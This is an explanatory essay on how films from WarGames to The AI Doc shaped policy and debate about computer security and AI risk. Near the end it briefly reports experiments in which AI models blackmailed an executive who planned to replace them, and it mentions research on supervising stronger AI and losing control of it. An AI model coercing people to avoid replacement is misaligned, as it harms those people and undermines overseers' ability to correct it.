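The best-known account of how *WarGames* influenced Ronald Reagan comes from the journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, which MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan* quotes at length. On 8 June 1983, Reagan interrupted a White House meeting to describe the film's plot, then asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether such a thing could happen. Vessey came back a week later and told him the problem was "much worse than you think". Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a secret directive on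 the security of government computers. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy.

Official records support the outline of the story. The White House's *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983) lists "War Games" at Camp David on Saturday 4 June, the day after it opened, and a meeting with congressional leaders about arms talks on the 8th. It does not record what anyone said. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, confirmed to MEL Magazine that Reagan later mentioned the film to members of Congress. Weinberg also remembered Nancy Reagan breaking the silence after the film by asking, "Could that really happen?" In Kaplan's account, her husband asked almost exactly the same question four days later. Both may have asked it, or the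 two memories may have merged.

A cover note in the CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), dated 7 September 1983, records a step between Reagan's question and the directive. A member of the National Security Council's staff had called together a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, twelve weeks after Reagan saw *WarGames*. The note does not mention the film, and officials might have revised a six-year-old directive anyway. But according to the note, the new draft also covered computers, which greatly changed its scope. Reagan's question could explain that addition, but so could the heavy press coverage in August 1983 of young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

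The film's role in Congress is easier to establish, because lawmakers showed clips from it at hearings. One was a September 1983 hearing of a House subcommittee chaired by Dan Glickman, where one of the Milwaukee hackers testified. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), testimony from Congress's auditors, found that Reagan's directive broadly matched what this subcommittee had recommended. Congress passed its first federal law against hacking in 1984 and a broader one in 1986.

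The idea behind the film had come from Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had been warning the Pentagon about intruders for years. He told the screenwriters that outsiders could reach supposedly sealed military systems because officers left a line open so they could work from home at weekends. Ware's warning reached President Reagan because one of the writers, Lawrence Lasker, arranged a screening through Nancy Reagan's office. Lasker was a family friend who had served the Reagans hors d'oeuvres at his parents' parties as a boy.

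On this evidence, *WarGames* was probably an accelerant. Specialists already knew that computers were vulnerable to intruders, but the film seems to have prompted Reagan to ask about the problem, and his government was drafting a response within three months. Reed does not describe Biden asking any such question. Reagan's directive covered only the film's warning about intruders, however. It did not address the danger of letting a machine control nuclear weapons, which an American general had told the writers he was glad to see them raise.

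### *The Day After* and the limits of a diary

The television drama *The Day After*, which has no AI in it, upset Reagan more. It shows a nuclear war destroying Lawrence, Kansas, and about 100 million Americans watched it on 20 November 1983. Reagan had seen a tape nearly six weeks earlier, and his *Diary Entry* (Reagan, 1983) for 10 October records that it "left me greatly depressed".

A private note that a president wrote the same day is much better evidence than an aide's recollection, and Reagan's shows a strong reaction without a change of mind. He concluded that the country had to do everything possible to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war, which was already his policy. Gizmodo's *Reagan Thought This 1983 Nuclear Apocalypse Movie Validated His Nuclear Policy* argues that he took *The Day After* as support for that policy. People have since linked the film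 to the arms treaty he signed with the Soviet Union in 1987, sometimes citing a telegram in which he supposedly thanked its director, Nicholas Meyer, but Meyer has called the telegram a myth.

Weinberg denied that any film had changed Reagan's policy on the Soviet Union or nuclear weapons, although he thought *WarGames* had reinforced views the president already held. The Washington Times (2018) put it more strongly, writing that *WarGames* "weighed on his mind long after the lights came up".

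The official record is also incomplete. The Reagan Library's list of films the Reagans watched does not include *The Day After*, and there is no public list for Biden. American law lets people request a former president's records five years after he leaves office, so the date of the *Dead Reckoning* screening might emerge in 2030. The date would show how far along the order was when Biden saw the film, but not what he thought of it.

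### Later officials and *The Final Reckoning*

Officials have continued to use AI fiction, mostly to illustrate worries they already had. In June 2025 Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on a House committee concerned with China, played a clip from *The Matrix* at a hearing on AI. Like General Selva's "Terminator conundrum", it was an image everyone in the room would recognise. Vice President JD Vance came closer to describing an influence when he said, in an interview published on 21 May 2025, that he was worried about AI and had read *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues. They wrote it as a forecast, but it has invented companies and a plot, and in one of its two endings AI kills nearly everyone.

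*Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* opened in America two days later. In the film, the Entity seizes one country's nuclear arsenal after another, and a fictional American president has to decide whether to attack the other nuclear powers before it controls every arsenal. Biden had dealt with a real version of this fear in November 2024, when he and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

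The film earned almost $600 million worldwide. Critics mostly admired its stunts, especially a long dive into the sunken submarine, but many complained about how much solemn explanation came first. No story seems to have emerged about a president watching it, and Congress was less willing to regulate AI than the White House had been in 2023. The day before the film opened, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, after objections from state governments, child safety campaigners and several Republican senators.

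## Don't Look Up and Oppenheimer as analogies for AI risk

Two films that are not about AI became standard comparisons for it in 2023. *Don't Look Up* (December 2021) is a comedy about a comet, which its director meant as a satire on climate change. *Oppenheimer* (July 2023) is a drama about the physicist who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. People who warn about AI cite *Don't Look Up* to criticise politicians and the public for ignoring them. They cite *Oppenheimer* to ask what scientists owe the world when they build something dangerous. Both comparisons are easy to grasp, but AI differs from a comet and a bomb in ways that matter to the argument.

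### The comet and its audience

In Adam McKay's *Don't Look Up*, two astronomers, played by Leonardo DiCaprio and Jennifer Lawrence, discover a comet that will hit Earth in about six months and kill everyone. The American president brushes them off, then sends rockets to deflect the comet. She calls the rockets back when a technology billionaire who funds her campaigns finds valuable minerals in the comet and wants to break it up and mine them. Her supporters chant "Don't look up" even after the comet becomes visible. The mining plan fails, and the comet kills almost everyone.

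Doyle observes in *Communicating climate change in Don't Look Up* that the film works as climate communication although it never refers directly to climate change. The lack of a direct reference also made the film easy to reuse as an analogy, because a writer could replace the comet with another danger without changing the story.

Viewers watched 152.29 million hours of *Don't Look Up* in its first full week on Netflix and 321.52 million in its first 17 days, according to KFI AM 640's *'Don't Look Up' Tops Netflix Movie Viewership For Third Consecutive Week* (2022). *Have You Watched All of Netflix's Top 10 Most Popular Movies?* (Lee, 2025) ranks it fourth among the service's films, with 171.4 million views in its first 91 days. What's on Netflix puts the 91-day total at 408.6 million hours, so nearly four-fifths of that viewing took place in the first 17 days. The film was no longer news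 when Max Tegmark applied it to AI sixteen months after its release, but he could assume that readers knew the plot.

### Tegmark's thirteen excuses

Tegmark, the physicist who had written the 2014 article with Hawking, compared the response to AI risk with the film in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*. TIME published the essay on 25 April 2023, the month after his Future of Life Institute published its pause letter. He begins by supposing that astronomers have found an asteroid and that half of them give it at least a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. He says that half of AI researchers had given AI the same odds, yet the most influential responses were denial, mockery and resignation. "Sadly, I now feel that we're living the movie," he writes. The 2014 article had used an analogy with aliens for the same purpose.

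Tegmark then matches each of thirteen excuses for ignoring an asteroid with something people say about AI. Most of his argument is in six of them. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and superintelligence is AI far beyond human level.

| Excuse about the asteroid | What people say about AI | Tegmark's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no asteroid" | Only brains can be intelligent | Intelligence is information processing, and silicon can do it too |
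| "It won't hit us for a long time" | AGI is decades away | Leading researchers have shortened their forecasts |
| "Mentioning the asteroid distracts from more pressing problems" | Bias and job losses matter more | Extinction would make every other problem irrelevant |
| "We'll be fine even if the asteroid hits us" | A machine cannot be conscious or evil | People wiped out the West African black rhino without hating it |
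| "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable" | Superintelligence could end disease and poverty | Only if people can control it |
| "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first" | A pause would help China | Nobody wins a race to build a machine that nobody controls |

He criticizes the companies most harshly. He points out that the industry had taught powerful AI to write code, connected it to the internet, let outside programmers build on it and started an arms race over it, all of which people used to advise against.

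His rhino example is a good reply to anyone who thinks a dangerous machine must be malicious, a mistake that pictures of the Terminator encourage. His answer about distraction is weaker. He shows that extinction would matter more than bias if it happened, but the critics complained that talk of extinction takes attention away from bias now. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, which did not find this effect in individuals, are a better answer to the critics.

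The essay reached some readers through other outlets. The technology site Futurism covered it in Harrison Dupré's *MIT Professor Compares Ignoring AGI to "Don't Look Up"*. David Sirota, who devised the film's story with McKay, interviewed Tegmark about AI and the proposed pause on his podcast, Lever Time. The episode was advertised with a reference to an older film, as an explanation of the "(small!) probability it becomes the Terminator". McKay was still applying *Don't Look Up* to the climate in December 2025, when he talked to a network of climate journalists (Adami, 2025, *'Don't Look Up' Director Calls for Urgency in Climate Change Coverage*). The comparison with AI seems to have circulated mainly among people who were already warning about it and the journalists who covered them.

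### How AI differs from a comet

The astronomers in *Don't Look Up* are right, and the audience knows it. When they put the chance of an impact at 99.78 percent, the president proposes calling it 70. The joke works because nobody could honestly disagree with the astronomers, but researchers do honestly disagree about whether AI could end humanity.

Tegmark's figure for AI researchers comes from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. It had 738 respondents, about 17 percent of those invited. They gave a median probability of 10 percent that people would fail to control advanced AI, leading to extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. On a broader question, about AI causing the same outcomes in any way, the median was 5 percent. The narrower possibility can't be more likely than the broader one, so many of these answers were probably rough guesses. Astronomers, by contrast,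 can check each other's estimates of an orbit against the next night's observations.

A 10 percent chance of a deadly impact would be reason enough to build the rocket, so Tegmark's argument does not require certainty. But the estimate must be roughly right, and someone who thinks the true chance is one in a million has no reason to accept the comparison.

The astronomers also calculate the comet's arrival date on the night they find it, whereas AI timelines are only forecasts, and they change. Tegmark quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years but now thought it might take 20 or less. With forecasts like this, governments have no deadline, and there is no year in which the absence of a disaster would prove the warning wrong.

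The largest difference between AI and the comet in *Don't Look Up* is that people are building AI. Netflix's *'Don't Look Up' Inspires Powerful Conversations About the Climate Crisis* quotes the psychologists Barbara Hofer and Gale Sinatra, who make a similar point about climate change, the film's original subject. They write that individuals "may be powerless against a comet" but can act to stop fuelling climate change. AI resembles climate change in this respect, because it becomes dangerous only if people go on building it. Preventing the disaster therefore requires the consent of companies that expect to profit, rather than a rocket.

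Some of the people who warn about AI also run AI companies, whereas in *Don't Look Up* the astronomers who give the warning and the billionaire are on opposite sides. Tegmark quotes Sam Altman's description of the worst case as "lights-out for all of us". Altman was running OpenAI when he said it, so he resembles both the astronomers and the billionaire.

Finally, the astronomers in *Don't Look Up* have a plan that would probably have worked, whereas Tegmark admits that he and other AI safety researchers have so far "failed to develop a trustworthy plan". He wants a pause partly to give them time to find one. He calls the film an even better parody of the response to AI than of the response to climate change. That may be true of its portrayal of denial, but its moral, that politicians should have let the experts solve the problem, suits climate change better because climate scientists know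 what would reduce the danger.

### What the satire did to concern about the climate

Using the comet in *Don't Look Up* to warn about AI also brings in the film's ridicule, so it matters how audiences responded to that ridicule. Climate scientists were delighted with the film. Peter Kalmus, whom Netflix quotes, called it the most accurate film he had seen about society's "terrifying non-response to climate breakdown". But Kalmus did not need persuading. The campaign group Climate Outreach asked whether the film would interest new groups of people, cross party lines and leave viewers feeling able to act.

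Concern about climate change was already growing when Don't Look Up came out. DW, the German broadcaster, cited a September 2021 study in which 33 percent of Americans were alarmed about it, a sharp increase. A communication researcher argued in The Conversation that the film was undeniably driving attention to climate change through agenda-setting. That is plausible given the size of the film's audience, but viewing figures alone do not establish it.

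In *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, the political scientists Merry and Payne used a nationally representative survey of 2,045 Americans from April and May 2022, four months after the film's release. They compared viewers with non-viewers on concern about climate change, motivation to act and support for policies. They also measured how absorbed viewers were in the story ("narrative transportation"). Among both Democrats and Republicans, deeply absorbed viewers held stronger pro-environmental attitudes. Because the survey took place at one point in time, it cannot establish whether the film moved people who became absorbed in it or whether people who already cared about the climate found it more absorbing.

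Marshall and Lu, in *Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, found something less encouraging. They work for Potential Energy, a group that markets climate action, and drew on a national survey with more than 2,700 responses. They report these changes in support for immediate government action among people who watched the film:

| Viewers | Change in support |
|---|---|
| Democrats | +1% |
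| Independents | +9% |
| Republicans | −15% |

If the film caused these changes, it alienated the group that climate campaigners most needed to win over. But the percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how Marshall and Lu matched viewers with non-viewers, because Republicans who chose to watch the film may already have differed from other Republicans.

The two surveys may not conflict. Republicans who were deeply absorbed in *Don't Look Up* may have become more worried about the climate, while a larger number may have been annoyed by its jokes about a president much like Donald Trump. Merry and Payne's result is about the first group, and Marshall and Lu's averages include both.

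A randomised experiment on other films gives a hint about tone. *Joy* (McCormick, Aldous et al., 2024) randomly assigned 352 Americans to watch a clip from *The Crown*, *Promised Land* or the documentary *Thank You for the Rain*. Participants reported their environmentally friendly actions before viewing and four weeks later. Those who said they had felt joy reported more action afterwards, as did those who had felt fear, though that link was weaker. The researchers did not assign emotions at random, and they excluded people who denied climate change, so the result does not show how sceptics respond to being mocked.

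None of these studies covered AI. American opinion on climate change had split along party lines for years, but opinion on AI risk had no clear partisan divide in 2023, so the same comparison might have alienated fewer people when Tegmark used it than when McKay did. It still portrays anyone who doubts the danger as foolish or corrupt.

### Nolan and the "Oppenheimer moment"

Christopher Nolan himself brought *Oppenheimer* into the AI debate, although he had not made the film with AI in mind. In an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (Mecklin, 2023), he said that nuclear war had been his biggest fear as a teenager in England in the 1980s. His previous film, *Tenet*, referred to Oppenheimer, and one of its actors, Robert Pattinson, then gave him a book of the physicist's speeches. "I don't make films to send a message," he added. He finished shooting *Oppenheimer* in May 2022,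 six months before ChatGPT came out.

In the week before *Oppenheimer* opened, Nolan took part in a panel in New York with the television presenter Chuck Todd. Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an 'Oppenheimer moment'* reports that Nolan turned to AI when answering a question from Todd that mentioned quantum physics and the taming of the atom. Nolan said leading AI researchers "literally refer to this – right now – as their Oppenheimer moment" and were looking to history to learn what responsibilities scientists have when a new technology may have unintended consequences.

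He was more critical of their employers. Quartz quoted him on innovators in Silicon Valley who "don't want to take responsibility" for what their algorithms do. He found that idea terrifying when applied to AI because AI systems would eventually "be in charge of nuclear weapons", as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2023) quoted him. Euronews (2023) reported that he also linked the subject to the Hollywood strikes, because he thought both disputes were about keeping innovators accountable.

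Nolan did not name the researchers, but independent reporting supports his claim. Days before the panel, Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported from Anthropic that some employees compared themselves to modern Oppenheimers. The comparison was therefore already in use inside at least one AI company before Nolan brought it to a much bigger audience.

*Oppenheimer* opened on 21 July 2023 and took $976.1 million worldwide on a budget of $100 million, according to The Numbers' *Oppenheimer (2023)*. That was far more than *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*, whose villain is an AI, earned that summer. *Oppenheimer* took $329.9 million in the United States, which is roughly 30 million tickets, about ten times as many as *Transcendence* sold there. The following March it won seven Academy Awards, including best picture and best director (Buckley, *'Oppenheimer' dominates Academy Awards with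 7 Oscars*, 2024).

The film worked as a news hook because editors already covering its release could add a warning about AI from a famous director. AI had been front-page news since the spring, so the interviews cannot have started the peak in attention, but they may have prolonged it. Nolan repeated the remark in a radio interview that Michigan Public (2023) carried in August, and TechRadar later ran it as a quote of the day, introducing him as the director of *The Odyssey* (2026).

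### How AI differs from the bomb

The atomic bomb was a secret project of the American government, which paid for it, chose its purpose and was its only customer. Oppenheimer had no say in the final decision to use it. Most advanced AI, by contrast, is developed by competing companies that sell it to almost anyone. A government can restrain these companies by passing a law, which makes AI easier to regulate in one respect than a weapon the government itself wants. But there is no single laboratory to close, and no one directs all AI development as General Groves directed the bomb project.

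The physicists also knew that a working bomb would destroy a city, though they were unsure how large the explosion would be or whether the first device would work. AI researchers, by contrast, disagree about whether the worst outcome is possible. Most of what AI systems do is useful or harmless, so a developer can reasonably hope to keep the benefits and avoid the disaster.

Nolan's phrase "unintended consequences" fits AI better than the bomb, because the destruction of Hiroshima was intended. Oppenheimer failed to prevent the arms race that followed, and the film ends with him telling Albert Einstein that he believes they did start a chain reaction that would destroy the world. The word "moment" in "Oppenheimer moment" suits the bomb better. The first test, Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, and everyone present knew that the world had changed. AI companies release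 one model after another, and it may be impossible to tell which release was the last chance to stop.

Nolan's remark about nuclear weapons concerns the practical question of whether armies should let software control missiles, and it does not depend on the analogy between AI and the bomb. *WarGames* had raised the same question forty years earlier.

### The calculation about the atmosphere

The fear that the bomb would set fire to the air first drew Nolan to the story. He told Mecklin that the scientists could not completely rule this out and "went ahead anyway", which he considered the most dramatic situation in history.

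In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. An atomic explosion is hot enough to make some light nuclei fuse, which releases energy. If fusing nitrogen nuclei heated the surrounding air enough to make more nitrogen fuse, the reaction could spread around the planet. Hans Bethe, another physicist, soon concluded that it would not. In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They compared the energy that heated air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as radiation, using assumptions that favoured ignition. The losses were still larger, so any reaction would die out. They nevertheless recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and there was little experimental data.

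Nolan's account makes the test sound like more of a gamble than Bethe thought it was. The idea that the physicists accepted specific odds comes mainly from Arthur Compton, a senior scientist on the project. He recalled in 1959 that he would have stopped if the chance had been above about three in a million. Bethe denied there had been any such chance.

Writers on AI used the episode long before the film. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Nick Bostrom described the Trinity test as the first such risk that people had created, because for a time nobody knew whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. In 2025 Tegmark and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a very powerful AI. Tegmark put it at about 90 percent, some 300,000 times Compton's limit for the Trinity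 test.

The two numbers have different foundations, however. The physicists could set an upper limit on the danger because they understood the forces involved, whereas Tegmark and his colleagues had to extrapolate from games in which a weaker AI model tried to supervise a stronger one. Their proposal is more persuasive as a demand that companies calculate the risk before building a system than as an estimate of that risk.

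Even good physicists can get a calculation wrong. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares the atmosphere calculation with a later one, for a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1954. Its designers expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react.

### Alarmism, flattery and the arms race

Quillette's *One Year Since the AI Pause Petition* (2024) criticizes such comparisons as alarmist in its subheading, noting that imagining something terrible does not mean it will happen. That is true, but it is a stronger objection to the comet analogy than to the case for existential risk. Tegmark offers a survey and an explanation of how a competent machine with the wrong goals could do harm, and critics can examine both. The film adds an ending in which everyone dies, which is neither evidence nor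 an explanation. He could have made the same argument using an asteroid with a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction, without mentioning the film, although fewer people would probably have read it.

Another complaint is that the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" flatters developers. It treats a company's product as equal to the atomic bomb, which may appeal to investors, and casts its chief executive as a tormented genius. Altman told The New York Times in March 2023 that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday. The day after the film opened, he wrote that he had hoped it would inspire children to become physicists, but that it had failed to do that.

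Nolan, though, meant the comparison as a demand for accountability, and Oppenheimer's life is not a flattering model. The government revoked his security clearance in 1954, and Mecklin writes that his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was key to that decision. Den of Geek's *Christopher Nolan* reported that Nolan found the researchers' awareness of the parallel hopeful, but added that it was not necessarily comforting to anyone who knows Oppenheimer's story. The comparison may also be too kind to company heads, because Oppenheimer could not have stopped the army from using the bomb, while the head of an AI company can decide not to release a model.

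The objection with the most evidence is that comparing AI to the atomic bomb can encourage people to build it faster. Four days after *Oppenheimer* opened, Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, published an essay in The New York Times called "Our Oppenheimer Moment", in which he urged the United States not to hold back from making AI weapons. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. A year later President Trump's order for the Genesis Mission, a government programme to use AI in science, compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. Officials already knew about the Manhattan Project, so *Oppenheimer* probably had little influence on the commission's recommendation or Trump's order.

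Tegmark responds to the fear of China by calling a race to superintelligence "a suicide race", because the machine would defeat whoever built it. His argument holds only if nobody can control the machine, which his opponents doubt. The history of the atomic bomb gives another reason to question racing. The Americans raced to build the bomb because they feared a German one, but Germany never came close. When this became clear in late 1944, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, and nearly all his colleagues stayed. The same history is awkward for advocates of restraint, since the plan for international control that Oppenheimer helped draft in 1946 failed and the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later.

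In April 2024, nine months after Karp's essay, Austrian foreign minister Alexander Schallenberg opened a conference in Vienna on autonomous weapons. He called it "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation" and asked governments to agree on limits.

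## The AI Doc and Artificial: films about real AI companies in 2026

Two films in 2026 depicted AI companies directly, whereas people who compared AI to a comet or an atomic bomb had drawn on films about other subjects. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is a documentary in which a worried father-to-be interviews the people building AI and their critics. *Artificial* is a drama about Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI and his return. *The AI Doc* reached Netflix on 15 September, a week after warnings from Anthropic researchers had alarmed Congress. The Netflix date was already public three weeks before the warnings, though some people suspected the timing was planned.

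### A father asks the experts

Daniel Roher, who won an Academy Award for the documentary *Navalny*, directed *The AI Doc* with Charlie Tyrell. Two of the producers, Daniel Kwan and Jonathan Wang, had won Academy Awards for *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. The film premiered at the Sundance festival on 27 January 2026. In *“The AI Doc” Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*, an article on the festival's site, Silverstein (2026) reports that Roher refused the project at first and, for a while, regretted agreeing to it.

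Roher, who was expecting his first child, asks his interviewees what sort of world the child will live in. Their answers range from dread to delight. One calls AI "the last mistake humans will ever get to make", while another says there has never been a better time to have a child. When asked about raising a child alongside AI, Altman calmly replies that he is not scared and that he is expecting a child himself in March. Roher and Tyrell don't decide who is right. Roher ends up as an "apocaloptimist", someone who takes the dangers seriously but thinks people can still influence how AI develops.

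The filmmakers talked to about 140 people before choosing more than 40 to interview. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg declined. The table lists some of those who agreed and the views they are generally known for.

| Interviewee | Background | Known for arguing that |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone |
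| Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Advanced AI is worth building despite a risk of extinction |
| Peter Diamandis | Founder of the XPRIZE Foundation | Technology will bring abundance |
| Timnit Gebru | Co-author of *Gender Shades* | Companies' present harms matter more than speculation about superintelligence |
| Emily Bender | Linguist at the University of Washington | Chatbots produce text without understanding it, and companies exaggerate their abilities |

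This is a wider range of opinion than *Do You Trust This Computer?* or *Coded Bias* offered, but it is easy to lose track of who disagrees with whom. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* contrasts believers such as Altman with critics such as Bender and Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology. But Harris fears that AI will become too powerful, while Bender thinks its makers are overselling it. Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) introduced the film by saying that the executives, researchers and critics in it "all voice similar concerns", which leaves out their dispute over whether existential risk from AI is real at all.

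### Access and scrutiny

Critics mostly liked the film, though not passionately. According to Wikipedia's *The AI Doc*, 90 percent of the 48 reviews on Rotten Tomatoes were positive, while Metacritic, which averages review scores, gave it 65 out of 100 based on ten reviews. Both figures make sense if many reviewers thought the film was good but few thought it was excellent.

The main complaint is that Roher gained access to powerful people but did not examine them closely enough. Engadget's reviewer found the film more anxious than rigorous and thought anyone who already followed the industry would learn little from it. The reviewer wanted to hear more from Gebru, who appears only briefly and links AI development to what she calls "techno-fascism" in Silicon Valley. The reviewer preferred the approach of *Ghost in the Machine*, another 2026 documentary, which connects Silicon Valley's ideas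 with the history of eugenics.

Part of the problem is that the film has little time for each interviewee. It lasts 104 minutes, so 40 interviewees would get about two and a half minutes each even if Roher had left out his family and the animations. That is long enough for Altman to make a memorable remark about fatherhood, but not for an interviewer to question him in detail about OpenAI's record. Roher's worry as a parent probably helps him get executives to speak frankly about their feelings, but it is less useful for finding out whether a company has kept its safety promises.

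Another complaint, that *The AI Doc* contains few concrete harms, is only partly fair. The film includes several, but covers them quickly before turning to a larger question about humanity's future. Silverstein mentions suicides linked to ChatGPT, deepfake abuse, apps that create fake nude pictures and the environmental impact of data centres. He also mentions an AI system that learned to blackmail a chief executive who was going to replace it. This probably refers to experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, in which AI models working for an invented company threatened to expose an executive's affair. If so, the example is evidence of what a model might do, since no real person was blackmailed.

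Engadget did think the film could be useful to people who occasionally try ChatGPT and don't know why it is controversial, but few of them can have seen it in a cinema. Focus Features, which Universal owns, released it in America on 27 March, and it had taken about $1 million by early May. At ten dollars a ticket, that is about 100,000 admissions, compared with nearly three million even for *Transcendence*.

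### The alarm of September 2026

The alarm began on Tuesday 8 September, when Jacob Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" within the decade. Coxon, a researcher, had left Anthropic after four months and given up his shares to speak publicly. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, published by Axios, that several current Anthropic employees backed him up. One of them, Evan Hubinger, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Another, Samuel Marks, thought it could happen in the next few years.

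Their warning was not new, since Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all signed the carefully worded, one-sentence 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Coxon went further in his post, giving a date for the danger and accusing his former colleagues of believing in it while they kept working. Some of them promptly agreed.

By Friday dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats but including a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. Their proposals varied a great deal:

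- Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI.
- Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill that would make developers build a "kill switch" into every AI system so that a person could turn it off.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a select committee with members from both parties.

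The leaders who control what Congress votes on were much less enthusiastic. The House was due to sit for only four more days before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. Many Democrats talked about what they would do in 2027 if they won a majority. A senior committee Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. Public attention and some politicians' support for action had risen very quickly, but a new law was not much closer.

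These events could have happened without a film. Coxon and the colleagues who supported him had worked inside an AI company, and Solender's account of the reaction in Congress does not mention *The AI Doc*. Some of the people involved may have seen it in the spring, but nobody has said that it influenced them.

### Who chose 15 September

Netflix's date was already settled when Coxon posted. *Sundance Documentary ‘The AI Doc’* (Moore, 2026), an article on the fan site What's on Netflix, had announced it by 18 August. Moore also explains that, under Universal's deal with Netflix, the studio's documentaries and live-action films typically spend four months on the streaming service Peacock, then ten months on Netflix. The September date therefore depended mostly on when the film had reached Peacock, which depended on its cinema release in March.

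| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 January | Premiere at Sundance |
| 27 March | Release in American cinemas |
| By 18 August | The date of the Netflix release is public |
| 8 September | Coxon posts his warning |
| 9 September | News of similar warnings from current Anthropic staff; Luna calls for a special session |
| 11 September | Axios reports that dozens of members of Congress want action |
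| **15 September** | ***The AI Doc* arrives on Netflix** |

The closeness of the last few dates made people suspicious. The day after the release, Becker (2026), in *What Are the Odds?* on the conservative American site RedState, linked the "AI doomer doc" to the moves in Congress to regulate AI and require kill switches. On release day, The News International's *Netflix’s ‘The AI Doc’ sparks questions over its release timing* (2026) reported that some social media users were calling the film propaganda. The Pakistani newspaper also mentioned talk of money from the Open Society and Ford foundations, and suggested viewing the release as a "narrative op", an organised attempt to control how people see an issue.

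The dates rule out the version of this theory in which Netflix released the film to take advantage of the alarm or to help the bills that followed it. Becker describes the film in the headline as three years in the making, which makes a quick response to a bill unlikely. Even if the filmmakers received foundation money, it would not explain the timing, because a grant to a production does not decide when Universal's licence passes from Peacock to Netflix.

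The dates alone do not rule out that somebody timed the warnings to come just before the film, since the Netflix date was public by 18 August. But nothing connects Coxon with the film's release, and he had just left his job, which is a simpler explanation for when he spoke. A group promoting the documentary would also have been taking a strange risk by putting out a much bigger story a week early, when curious viewers could not yet find the film on Netflix.

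The alarm made the film more topical, as the Snowden disclosures had done for *Person of Interest*. The News International noted that Amodei had written a long essay calling for AI development to slow down, and that Altman and Musk had supported the push for safety. Netflix subscribers could now watch Amodei and Altman discuss the same danger in interviews filmed before the alarm. The alarm also caused the suspicion about *The AI Doc*, since hardly anyone in a quieter month would have asked why a documentary was moving from Peacock to Netflix.

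### How many people watched, and what campaigners wanted from them

*The AI Doc* did not reach Netflix's worldwide top ten English-language films for 14 to 20 September (Netflix, 2026). Tyler Perry's *Why Did I Get Married Again?* led the list with 9.7 million views, and *Shrek* was tenth with 2.2 million. *The AI Doc* must therefore have had no more than about 2.2 million views in its first six days on Netflix.

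A worldwide list is a harsh test for this film, however. Moore had announced the release only for the United States, although The News International described it as global. If it was on Netflix only in the United States, it was competing with films available in many more countries. Netflix's figure also excludes people who had already watched it on Peacock or who rented it from Amazon or YouTube. The film could have been fairly popular in America without making the list, but it still cannot have reached anything like the audience of *The Social Dilemma*.

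The Center for Humane Technology had helped to promote *The Social Dilemma*, and it was even more closely connected with *The AI Doc*, in which three of its co-founders appear. In *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026), a message to supporters on release day, the Center asked each reader to share the film with five people and to host a screening. It hoped for "massive public pressure" that would change laws and companies' incentives, and for a moment that would permanently alter the course of AI. The Center did plan to use the release for political ends, as some of the suspicious commentators believed, but it announced the plan openly.

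The message also claimed that hundreds of millions of people could now conveniently see the film. That figure reflects how many people might have had access to it, not how many watched. One of the first replies came from a reader in Australia who could not find it anywhere. Another came from Sister Rose Pacatte, who had heard Harris and others discuss AI and the documentary at a Vatican-sponsored event in Rome in May. The campaign had evidently been running for months before Netflix showed the film.

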